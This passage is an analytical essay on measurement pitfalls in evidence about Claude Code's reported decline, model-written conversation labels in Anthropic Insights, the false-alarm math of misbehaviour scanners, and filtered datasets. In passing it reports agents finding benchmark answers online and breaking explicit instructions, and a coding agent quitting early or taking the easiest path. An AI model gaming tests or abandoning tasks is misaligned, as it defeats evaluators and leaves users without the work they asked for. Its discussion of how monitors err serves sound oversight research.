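| Transition | 23 | 2.8 | 14,400 | 41,000 | 108,800 |
| Degraded | 16 | 2.0 | 14,900 | 30,000 | 96,900 |

The logs contain about 13 times as many edits from the degraded period as from the good one. Reads also increased, but by much less, from 540 to about 1,900 a day. The report's statement that the model "stopped reading code before modifying it" is therefore too strong.

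Laurenzo called the work environment "very consistent", but by Vanik's own account the number of simultaneous sessions rose from between one and three in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. A change in the mix of work can lower the ratio of reads to edits without any change in the agent. For example, if unfamiliar code takes 8 reads per edit and routine follow-up takes 1.5, the average is 6.7 when 80% of edits are to unfamiliar code and 2.0 when 8% are. With the totals above, edits to unfamiliar code would have increased from about 930 to 1,190, while routine edits grew nearly sixtyfold.

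The weekly figures suggest that the kind of work affects the ratio a lot. The ratio fell 71%, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first full week of February. That fall is as large as the one in the headline, but it happened during the good period, before adaptive thinking arrived.

Subagents could also have lowered the ratio. They made 26% of Vanik's requests in March, and if an agent hands its reading to a subagent, a count of the main agent's calls will include the edit and miss the reads. A commenter on Hacker News suggested instead that dozens of agents had added code so quickly that nobody could maintain the codebase. Vanik could have distinguished between these explanations by calculating the ratio within each project and kind of task, counting subagents the same way throughout. Splitting it by model would also have helped, because Opus 4.6 became available partway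 through the good period.

The totals also show that some of the other comparisons are based on very few events. The model's admissions of its own errors tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 tool calls, but 0.1 per 1,000 is only one or two messages in the whole good period. User interruptions are better evidence. They rose from about 15 to about 570, or from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls, a rate that accounts for the extra activity. Vanik was clearly interrupting more often, but supervising ten sessions instead of two may be part of the reason.

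### Signature length as a proxy for thinking

In the format that Anthropic documents, each block of thinking comes with a signature, a long string of characters that users can't read. The signatures remained in Vanik's logs after the thinking text disappeared. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so Vanik used signature length as a proxy to estimate how much the model was thinking once the text was gone.

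| Period | Estimated median thinking, in characters |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

A correlation of 0.971 means that a straight-line fit to signature length accounts for about 94% of the variation in text length in those blocks (0.971² = 0.94). It doesn't show that the same line works for blocks without text. If an update had made every signature 30% shorter, the correlation among the new blocks could still have been 0.971, and every estimate would have been 30% too low.

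Vanik's logs could have been used to check this, because the text disappeared gradually. On 8 March, 58% of blocks lacked it and the rest still had it. Comparing the two kinds of block from that day, for similar work, would have shown whether those without the text had shorter signatures. Comparing reads per edit in the same sessions would have tested whether removing the text was associated with worse behaviour.

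The evidence for the earlier fall is stronger because the logs still held the text in late February. Cherny didn't dispute the fall and suggested adaptive thinking as a likely cause. In March the estimate rose slightly, from 560 to 600 characters, so the proxy showed no further drop when the text disappeared or when Anthropic lowered the default effort.

This proxy would also miss turns in which the model does no thinking, since they presumably have no thinking block and therefore no signature to measure. Cherny found such turns. If the model stopped thinking on turns that looked easy, where its blocks had been short, the median length of the remaining blocks would go up.

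Vanik's report also used the proxy to argue that thinking had come to depend on the load on Anthropic's servers. The median signature in the best hour of the day was 2.6 times as long as in the worst before the text disappeared, and 8.8 times as long afterwards. *Thinking Depth Regression* repeated the 8.8 figure as a sign of dependence on load. The best hour in the later period, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks, and 6 a.m. had 50. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also 2.6.

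### A detector without an earlier record

Claude Code lets users add a hook, a script that runs automatically at a set point. Vanik's hook ran whenever the agent was about to stop. It searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", and if it found one, it sent the agent back to work. Vanik reports 173 hits in the 17 days after 8 March and none before, and proposes the hook as an early warning that Anthropic could monitor across all its users.

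What a detector records depends on three quantities:

recorded events = true events × share of them that occur while the detector runs × sensitivity

If the detector isn't running, the record is zero whatever the agent does. Vanik didn't publish an installation date, but the report calls the hook "unnecessary during the good period" and explains that each phrase was added after a specific incident. The hook therefore almost certainly didn't exist in early February, so the zero from that period is no evidence about the agent's behaviour.

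The phrase list also grew over time, which could explain some of the rise in hits. There were 8 on 8 March, none from 9 to 13 March and 43 on 18 March. The daily counts supposedly cover only the IREE projects, yet they add up to 176, more than the total of 149 from the counts by category.

The hook only searches text, so Vanik could easily have fixed this by running the final script over every saved message where the agent stopped, in both periods. At the degraded period's rate of about 1.5 hits per 1,000 tool calls, the good period would have produced about 25 hits, so finding none would have been strong evidence of a change. At least one Hacker News reader searched old sessions for the phrases but didn't share the results.

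Even this would favour the conclusion somewhat, since Vanik chose the phrases from incidents that had already caused annoyance. The agent may have used other words when it tried to stop in February. A fairer list would come from reading a random sample of final messages from both periods with the dates hidden. This would also show how many hits are false alarms, since the script flags "existing bug" and "next session" wherever they appear, including in a report that the agent has fixed an existing bug. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports that the hook had no false positives but doesn't describe any check.

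The report's most quoted percentage, a 642% rise in use of the word "simplest", has a similar weakness. *Thinking Depth Regression* attributed the rise to the model, but it occurred in Vanik's own prompts, where the published rates and word totals fit 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. The model's own use of the word rose by 74%, from 2.7 to 4.7 per 1,000 tool calls.

### Requests missing from February

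Analysts can often find missing records by comparing counts that have to agree. Vanik's report lists the following monthly totals.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts typed by the user | 7,373 | 5,608 | 5,701 |
| Requests to the model | 97 | 1,498 | 119,341 |
| Requests per prompt | 0.01 | 0.27 | 20.9 |

The report concludes from the last two columns that the same human effort used 80 times as many requests in March. But the model can't respond to a prompt without a request, and it usually needs several. A few prompts may share a request, for example when someone types again while the agent is busy, but 1,498 requests can't plausibly account for 5,608 prompts.

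If each February prompt led to only one request, the rise would be 21-fold. If each led to 20.9 requests, as in March, February would have had about 117,000 requests and there would be almost no rise. The table doesn't show where the actual rise falls between these two figures.

The prompt counts look sound. A separate table of Vanik's vocabulary covers 11,323 prompts from 1 February to 1 April, and the monthly totals for February and March add up to 11,309, which leaves a plausible 14 for 1 April. The fault is therefore in the request counts, and the tool calls confirm this. The good period alone had 16,400 calls, about ten times the 1,595 requests listed for January and February together, whereas March had roughly one call per request.

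Deletion is part of the cause. Vanik wrote that Claude had deleted the January logs, and warned other users on Hacker News that Claude Code removes old logs after 20 days by default. Under such a rule, the oldest period always has the fewest surviving records, so any count of activity appears to rise over time. The report marks January as incomplete because the first eight days are missing, but that can't explain why there are only 97 requests in the other 23. It has no such warning for February. Deletion can't be the whole cause, since the tool calls from those weeks survived. Perhaps the step that removed duplicate requests removed too many, or the two tables came from different files.

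The other cost figures depend on the same count. The report estimates that Vanik's usage would have cost $345 in February and $42,121 in March at standard prices. It also attributes to the decline an 8- to 16-fold increase in requests beyond what the extra sessions explain. That range is the 80-fold rise in requests divided by a five- to tenfold increase in sessions. A 21-fold rise would reduce the range to about 2 to 4, and if requests did not rise, the calculation would show no waste.

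Some of the good period's tool calls may be missing as well. If Vanik's prompts were spread evenly within each month, there were about 6 tool calls per prompt in the good period and about 33 in the degraded one. Yet the report describes agents that worked alone for half an hour in February and stalled every minute or two in March, which should have produced more tool calls per prompt in February than in March. If the surviving February sessions are an unusual subset, the figure of 6.6 reads per edit could be too high or too low.

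### Comparing the dates

Neither the bug that deleted thinking nor the word limit can explain the main comparison, because both came after the degraded period ended on 23 March. The bug was introduced on 26 March, so it could have affected the last week of Vanik's data, when interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 calls. The word limit came on 16 April, after the data ended.

The remaining possible cause is the lower default effort introduced on 4 March. But by the second half of February, reads per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to about 3, most of the way to the eventual 2.0. The change also may not have applied to Vanik. The report's self-described author wrote on Hacker News that the shallow thinking occurred with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. The new default wouldn't have affected someone who had chosen those settings before 4 March. Laurenzo also wrote that no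 combination of effort settings had fixed the agent's habit of stopping early or taking the easiest path.

InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. That may be true of the complaints in general, but at most one of the causes overlapped with the period in which Vanik measured the decline.

One of the later explanations also doesn't fit the dates. Sean Swanson, another user, analysed 119,866 requests and found that from 6 March Claude Code kept much of its cached text for five minutes instead of an hour, which used up subscribers' limits faster. In its last update, *Thinking Depth Regression* replaced this explanation with the bug from Anthropic's account. But the bug arrived on 26 March, so it can't have caused the 6 March change, which an Anthropic employee had already confirmed was deliberate. The change and the bug may both have used up people's limits,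 at different times.

Vanik and Laurenzo were right that something was wrong with Claude Code in March and that thinking had become much shorter by late February. They could not show that the shorter thinking caused the other changes, or how large those changes were. The day after Anthropic published its account, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that it showed the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". The account does show this for the product as a whole, but it doesn't confirm Vanik's figures, because it is mostly about other weeks.

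### What Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic had more data than any user but still took weeks to find the causes. It began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Such complaints are common. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* mentions that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", which OpenAI denied.

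Anthropic's tests had shown that lower effort made the model slightly less intelligent but meant much less waiting. The company judged this acceptable and later called it the wrong tradeoff. The tests may have been accurate for the average task but a poor guide to the hardest ones, which matter most to people like Vanik.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that starts each task in a new session would not trigger it. Willison had 11 sessions open that had been idle that long, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Averages over all users would also have hidden much of the damage. If a tenth of sessions are affected and their failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises only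 to 11%.

Anthropic's staff were also an unreliable sample of its users, because many ran versions of the program that the public didn't have. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A change to how the program displays thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Complaints had been coming in for weeks, and the company then took more than a week to confirm this one cause.

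The word limit passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If a model normally solves 60% of tasks, an evaluator needs about 4,200 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57%. During the dispute, a Hacker News commenter cited an outside tracker that showed no problem with Claude Code. Such a tracker can rule out a severe drop on the tasks it runs, but it will miss a loss of 3 points unless it is very large. It will also miss the deletion bug if its sessions are never idle.

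### Interrupted time series and comparison users

Comparing two averages, as Vanik did, attributes everything that differs between the periods to one cause. An interrupted time series at least takes account of what was already happening. The analyst measures the outcome at regular intervals, fits the trend before a known change, and checks whether the later values depart from it:

yₜ = a + b × t + c × Dₜ + d × Dₜ × (t − T) + error

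Here yₜ is the outcome in week t, T is the week of the change, and Dₜ is 0 before week T and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the change, c is the jump at the change, and d is the change in slope afterwards. The analyst should take T from a record of product changes, because if they pick the date at which the data look worst, some of the estimated jump will be due to chance.

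Vanik's weekly figures include four full weeks before the change of 4 March, with 6.3, 5.2, 2.8 and 3.2 reads per edit. A straight line fitted to their logarithms corresponds to a fall of 23% a week. Had that continued, the next four values, from 9 March, would have been 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. The actual values were higher, at 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. This is not credible evidence that lowering the effort made the agent read more before editing, because four points are too few to establish a trend and this one could hardly have continued for long. But it shows that the apparent harm in a before-and-after comparison can come entirely from a decline that was already under way.

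Daily figures would give more data points, but neighbouring days resemble each other, so the standard errors would have to allow for that. The method also can't separate the effect of the product change from anything else that happened the same week, such as Vanik's move to many more sessions.

For that, the analyst needs users who experienced the same weeks without the change. People who had set their effort to high before 4 March are an obvious choice, since the new default didn't apply to them. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts their change from everyone else's:

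effect = (default users after − default users before) − (high-effort users after − high-effort users before)

Suppose interruptions rose from 2.0 to 3.5 per 1,000 tool calls among people on the default, and from 1.8 to 2.8 among people who had chosen high effort. The rate rose by 1.5 in the first group but also by 1.0 in the second, so the new default accounts for only 0.5 of the first group's rise. The other 1.0 came from something that affected both groups.

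The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People who adjust their settings probably do harder work, so the analyst should check that the groups changed by similar amounts in the weeks before 4 March. For the deletion bug, a similar comparison could use sessions that were never idle for an hour.

Some Hacker News users served as an informal comparison group. One had kept effort on high since Opus 4.6 came out, still noticed the decline, and found that turning off adaptive thinking restored the earlier quality. Others had noticed nothing wrong. Such accounts are useful for deciding what to test, but people who had noticed a decline had more reason to join the thread and search their logs.

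Anthropic could have avoided most of this guesswork by keeping the old default for a small random group of users. It has since promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. If it chooses at random who gets each change first, the users still waiting will be a comparison group.

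## Labels written by a model in the Anthropic Insights pilot

In a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026, three outside research groups each asked questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and Claude wrote the answers. The groups never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check the records behind a count, as Ben Vanik could with one engineer's logs. A sample that large leaves very little sampling error in a percentage, so the accuracy of the results depends mostly on how often Claude mislabelled a conversation. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false cases for every real one.

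### How the pilot worked

The research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, and Claude answers it for every conversation. For multiple-choice questions, the tool tallies the answers. For open-ended ones, Claude answers in a sentence, software groups similar sentences by topic, and Claude names and describes each topic. Researchers receive only the names, descriptions and counts. All the conversations came from consumer accounts in April and May 2026.

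Anthropic's staff reword a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't because every new set of results needed a privacy review. Instead, they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

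### What the groups found

Anthropic chose the period for METR's Claude Code sample to span the release of a new model. For tasks done with each model, METR compared the actual time to Claude's estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI. According to Anthropic, preliminary results showed a significant speed-up from newer models over older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. METR had already checked the judge against 34 human estimates in its study of its own staff.

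A correlation shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones. To compare two models, METR also needs Claude's errors to be the same size for both. If Claude overestimates the unaided time by a factor b, then

measured improvement = true improvement × (b for the new model / b for the old model)

An error that doubles every estimate cancels out when two models are compared. But a newer model may write more code and longer reports for the same request, which could make the task look bigger. If Claude overestimated by a factor of 2.0 for the old model and 2.6 for the new one, METR would measure a 30% improvement even if there were none.

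*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) measured a different outcome, the work that developers kept. Across five model upgrades in Claude Code, scores on coding benchmarks rose by 5 to 18 points without a matching increase in kept work. Newer models could still save time, because someone who finishes a task sooner may not take on another one.

The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Claude labelled both sides from the same transcript, so a single misreading can affect both labels. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 conversations, Claude applies the labels "warm assistant" and "positive user" independently, each 20% of the time. In the other 100, a chatty style leads it to apply both. Users then appear positive in 49% of the "warm" conversations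 and 20% of the rest, although the labels are unrelated in 900 of the conversations. Oxford's findings may well be right, since people do respond to warmth, but the size of the association is hard to interpret without a separate measure of how users felt.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford studied 249,834 chatbot conversations in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). They found that the human led the work in 72% of the conversations and that 49.7% contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. The friction was often productive. They also found that people bring Claude a good deal of work that affects others or is hard to undo.

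### Wording, "not applicable" and the denominator

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes guidance on reading the results, which first warns against questions that force an answer. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the reply "nothing notable", Claude will find a fault every time, however small. For example, if the question is about users' attitudes to running, Claude could label someone who only asked for book recommendations as disliking running, on the assumption that readers prefer sedentary activities.

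The Stanford team mostly avoided this problem by offering a "not applicable" option or first asking whether the behaviour occurred at all. Both methods shrink the denominator, and readers can easily lose track of it. Shao and colleagues report that 56% of *assessable* conversations involved consequential or high-stakes work. Since 34% of all conversations had no task to assess, the share of all conversations is 0.56 × 0.66, or about 37%. Anthropic's announcement put the figure at over half of Claude conversations. The paper's abstract makes a similar slip when it says that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations. That percentage is 117,544 of the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn something. Those 117,544 make up 47% of all conversations.

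The wording of an option can also change what a percentage means. The option behind the 72% was called "human leads, AI assists", but it was defined as the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A person who has to supply a missing document fits that definition even if they then accept whatever Claude writes. In another of Stanford's questions, 81.5% of users were labeled "blunt", but that category included bare requests with no softening language, which most people probably wouldn't call blunt.

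### Unstable and overstated topic groups

The names of topic groups tend to overstate problems. The naming instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name an issue when asked to describe harms. Legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging can become "overconfidence". A group's name also tends to reflect its most worrying members. Such names help someone looking for problems to investigate, but Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a behaviour is.

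The groups are also unstable. The tool groups sentences with k-means, which starts with a set number of centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats until the groups settle. Different starting points can produce different groups, and Claude's wording varies too, so two runs on the same conversations will group them differently. Suppose 240 conversations show the same behaviour and the tool publishes only groups of at least 100. One run might put them all in one group. Another might split them into three groups of 80, which the tool would drop or merge with other groups. The behaviour would then seem to have vanished. The tool also puts each conversation in only one group per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

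Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for understanding what each category contains. By that standard, Stanford's 49.7% figure for friction, which came from a yes-or-no question, is stronger than its finding that users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those cases. The second figure came from open-ended groups, which the Stanford team sorted by hand into active and passive responses, and every conversation in a group received that group's label. A second run would be an easy way to check how much the 78.7% figure changes.

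### What validation there was

In Anthropic's first test of the tool, which used questions about topics, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. Anthropic had not validated the tool for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are the ones a safety team would most want to ask. It says nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support answers to those questions.

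For each of its questions, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the results with a model's labels. The model was right 56% of the time at first. The team then reworded the questions until the model reached 100% on the sampled conversations. This is a sensible way to find bad wording, but the final score doesn't estimate accuracy on other conversations, because the team tuned the questions to fit the sample. Even ten out of ten on new conversations would be weak evidence of high accuracy, because a model that is right 74% of the time would get that score about once in twenty tries.

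The team also measured how evenly the labels were spread across the options, using a score that is 0 when every conversation gets the same label and 1 when all labels are equally common. Several questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80, which Shao and colleagues took as a sign that the categories were meaningful. These scores show that the model didn't give every conversation the same label, but they don't show that the categories were meaningful, because labels chosen evenly at random would score close to 1.

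Nobody could check the final labels against the Claude conversations, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, and they expect a small number of errors. A larger failure might show up in the group descriptions, all of which Anthropic's staff read before releasing the results. They withdrew one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made its descriptions misleading. The same review could easily have missed a faulty question if its descriptions were believable.

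### False alarms and rare behaviour

Suppose a safety team uses a scanner to look for a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of 250,000 conversations. The scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 90% of the conversations that contain the behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 225 | 25 | 250 |
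| Behaviour absent | 2,498 | 247,252 | 249,750 |
| Total | 2,723 | 247,277 | 250,000 |

The scanner reports a rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, and only 8% of its flags are correct. The usual 95% margin of error is about 0.04 percentage points either way, so the dashboard would show a precise but wrong figure. The scanner would still report 1.0% if it missed every true case.

The error can be reversed if the team knows how often the scanner is wrong. Let π be the true rate, r the reported rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of true cases that the scanner caught and harmless records that it flagged by mistake:

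r = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives r = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π, and therefore

π = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the correct rate.

The trouble is that the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose the team believes the specificity is 99% but is off by a tenth of a percentage point:

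| Real specificity | Reported rate | Corrected rate, assuming 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.19% | 0.21% |
| 99.0% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.99% | −0.01% |

The corrected estimate doubles if the specificity is really 99.1% and becomes negative, which is impossible for a rate, if it is 98.9%. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.09%.

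To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point, the team would need about 38,000 records that it knew to be harmless. Even then, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to double the true rate, as the table shows. The correction therefore isn't much use for rare behaviours unless the scanner makes very few false alarms.

Model-written labels work better for common problems than for rare ones. If the model used Stanford's question about friction and flagged 90% of the conversations with friction and 20% of those without it, the true share would be about 42% instead of the measured 49.7%. The error would be noticeable, but friction would still be common.

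### False alarms in long sessions

Many scanners check each tool call separately, and the team then reports the share of sessions with at least one flag. False alarms accumulate over a session's n calls just as real incidents do, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a false-alarm rate p of 0.1% per call:

| Calls in the session | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
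| 1,000 | 63.2% |

If a new model makes 200 calls per session where the old one stopped at 50, the share of flagged sessions will almost quadruple, and the new model will look worse even if neither model ever does anything wrong.

The formula assumes that the mistakes are independent, and often they aren't. A session of legitimate security testing might set off the scanner repeatedly. If false alarms always came in bursts of ten, only about 2% of the 200-call sessions would contain a false alarm. The team therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole sessions of different lengths, not just on single calls.

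Scanning the whole session at once avoids repeated chances for a false alarm, but a model may miss one bad command among a thousand ordinary ones. Sensitivity would then fall as sessions got longer, and the agent with longer sessions might look better than it is.

Even when every label is correct, longer conversations have more chances to contain friction. In Stanford's data, high-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial tasks. If every turn had the same 10% chance of friction, 73% of the high-stakes conversations would contain some, compared with 50% of the trivial ones. Shao and colleagues think friction is likely more common in consequential and high-stakes work, but some or all of that difference could come from conversation length.

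### Checking flagged and unflagged records

A team that can read its own logs doesn't have to rely on an assumed specificity. It can draw one random sample from the flagged records and another from the unflagged ones, have people label both, and combine the results:

true rate = share flagged × share of flags that are right + share unflagged × share of those that are missed cases

In the example, suppose people read 300 flagged conversations and confirm 25. The flagged records then contribute 1.09% × 8.3%, or about 0.09 percentage points. Suppose they also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing. This rules out only a miss rate above about 0.1%, and because nearly all records are unflagged, the true rate could be 0.09% or about twice that. The easiest way to improve the estimate is usually to read more of the unflagged records that the scanner rated most suspicious, and to weight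 them so that they don't count for more than their share of the log.

Many teams check only the logs that the model flags. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They searched the logs from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviours the researcher describes. They then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand to validate the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are right.

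Precision is enough to confirm single cases, such as the eight in which an agent had found the answers to the test online. But Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks. For a figure like that, misses matter as well:

true share = reported share × precision / sensitivity

With a precision of 90%, a reported share of 60% would mean a true share of 54% if the tool missed nothing and 72% if it missed a quarter of the cases. Reading only the flagged logs can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

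Automatic records can sometimes replace human readers in checking a model's labels. In its June study of coding expertise, Anthropic had a model label each Claude Code session by its main kind of work, then compared the labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed lines. The automatic record is valuable because it exists for every session and doesn't depend on a model's reading of the transcript.

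The comparison also runs in only one direction, from coding labels to code changes. The 90% supports the labels if code rarely changed in the other sessions, but gives them little support if it changed in 85% of them. It would also help to know what share of the sessions with code changes got a coding label, though that share needn't be close to 100%, since someone analysing data may write a little code along the way. A changed line shows only that the agent edited something, so it can't be used to check the study's harder labels, such as whether the user was an expert or the session succeeded.

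Anthropic reports that the model's labels correlated with the automatic records in the expected direction and agreed with a stronger model's labels on most sessions. But two models can make the same mistake, and Anthropic thinks Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

### Changes in the agent or the scanner

A scanner's sensitivity and specificity depend on the records it reads, which is why questions that worked on WildChat could fail on Claude's traffic. Releasing a new agent can also change sensitivity and specificity. For example, if the new agent discusses security more openly while it works, the scanner's specificity might drop from 99% to 98.5%. At a constant true rate of 0.1%, the reported rate would then rise from 1.09% to 1.59%, and the new agent would appear to misbehave 46% more often.

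The team can't detect this with labelled records from the old agent, because none of them contain the new agent's work. It has to label a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged records after each release of the agent. If the scanner changes instead, the team can run both versions on the old labelled records to see how much of a jump in the dashboard comes from the switch. If the agent and the scanner change in the same week, the team should keep the old scanner running alongside the new one until it has done both checks.

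Trends in rare behaviour are especially sensitive to such changes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might be leading users to distorted beliefs or to actions that conflict with their own values. Anthropic reported that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations was increasing over time. The increase may be real, but a small drop in the scanner's specificity could also produce one. If a behaviour's true rate stays at 0.1% and the scanner catches 90% of cases, a fall in specificity from 99.95% to 99.90% would raise the reported rate from 0.14% to 0.19%, an increase of about a third. Both versions of the scanner would look almost perfect in an ordinary accuracy test, so to confirm a trend of this size, someone has to check labels from the beginning and the end of the period separately.

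## Excluded conversations in the AI Observatory's reanalysis

Even perfect labels describe only the records available for sampling, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If a filter removes a conversation before sampling starts, that conversation can't affect the result, however large the sample is.

The AI Observatory, a public project from 2026, lets researchers examine conversations that one company's filter would have excluded. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions combined seven existing datasets into one containing 24,521 conversations. About 5,000 people had these conversations with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, between 2023 and 2025. Anka Reuel, who led the project with Shayne Longpre, told Guo that there is no independent source to corroborate what AI companies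 publish about how people use their products.

Anthropic's published method for studying how people use AI at work would have excluded about 48% of the Observatory's conversations, or roughly 11,800, as unrelated to work. These conversations differed from the rest, for example in how much harassment and sexual content they contained. The effect of excluding conversations on an overall rate depends on the share removed and how much they differ from the rest.

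Suppose harassment occurs in 1% of the kept conversations and 5% of the removed ones (both figures are invented). The overall rate would then be 0.52 × 1% + 0.48 × 5% = 2.9%, nearly three times the rate in the filtered data.

### A suitable filter and a wider claim

The filter is still appropriate for the original study. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure AI use across the tasks that make up the economy. A request for a bedtime story for someone's daughter isn't one of those tasks, so excluding it improves the measurement.

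Quoting the result as a description of everything people do with Claude would repeat the mistake that turned Stanford's share of assessable conversations into a share of all conversations. The result would still be correct for work, so changing the filter wouldn't help. Adding "of work conversations" when quoting the result would prevent the mistake.

A filter makes an error when it removes records relevant to the research question. It might discard a nurse's question about a drug because it looks like a private health worry, or a shop manager's request for help with an abusive customer because it looks like a personal quarrel. Such errors make even the narrow claim about work inaccurate. An analyst can find them by reading a random sample of the removed records, which also shows how those records differ from the rest.

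*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 1,039,785 ChatGPT conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Leaving out refusals makes sense in a study of failures that people don't notice, since a user can hardly miss a refusal. But a failure rate from this sample would be a poor guide to how the model behaves when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

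Companies publish some figures on use outside work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which personal use made up 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work, so a work filter would remove a far larger share of it than of the Observatory's collection. These figures show how much a filter would exclude, but not how often something goes wrong in the excluded conversations.

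### Shared and donated conversations

The Observatory's sampling frame is limited to conversations that people shared or donated. WildChat offered free access to a chatbot in return for consent. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users had to click through a pop-up agreeing that their data might be published or shared. Some still typed in sensitive personal information, so asking for consent doesn't reliably make people careful, but it presumably keeps some people away.

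Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues that public datasets skew towards casual use. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, though it also concedes that labs' own analyses often answer the labs' questions rather than those of outside researchers. The evidence on who contributes is a bit mixed. Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the most frequent users wrote more complex messages and did more professional work. WildChat's expanded release leans towards more engaged users than Bing's, which suggests less casual use. But Anthropic is comparing public datasets with Claude's users, who may do even more professional work.

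Public datasets also differ widely from one another. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, had a model apply the Observatory's categories to three of them. Adult and illicit content appeared in 1.8% of conversations from ShareGPT, 4.6% from WildChat and 10.4% from LMSYS. ShareGPT consists of conversations that people chose to share, and its compilers filtered out inappropriate examples. LMSYS comes from a free website for trying and comparing models. An equal mix of ShareGPT and LMSYS would have a rate of 6.1%, while a mix of nine ShareGPT conversations to one from LMSYS would have a rate of 2.7%. The Observatory's 48% also depends on how many conversations came from each of its seven sources, and it isn't an estimate for AI users in general.

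You can't tell exactly what a dataset contains from its name. *Invisible failures* counts 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat, but the copy of WildChat-1M that Suh and Chang used had 837,989, about a fifth fewer. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, contains about 3.2 million conversations because its makers removed toxic ones from the 4.8 million they had collected. A measurement of harassment in that release would include only what the toxicity filter missed or allowed.

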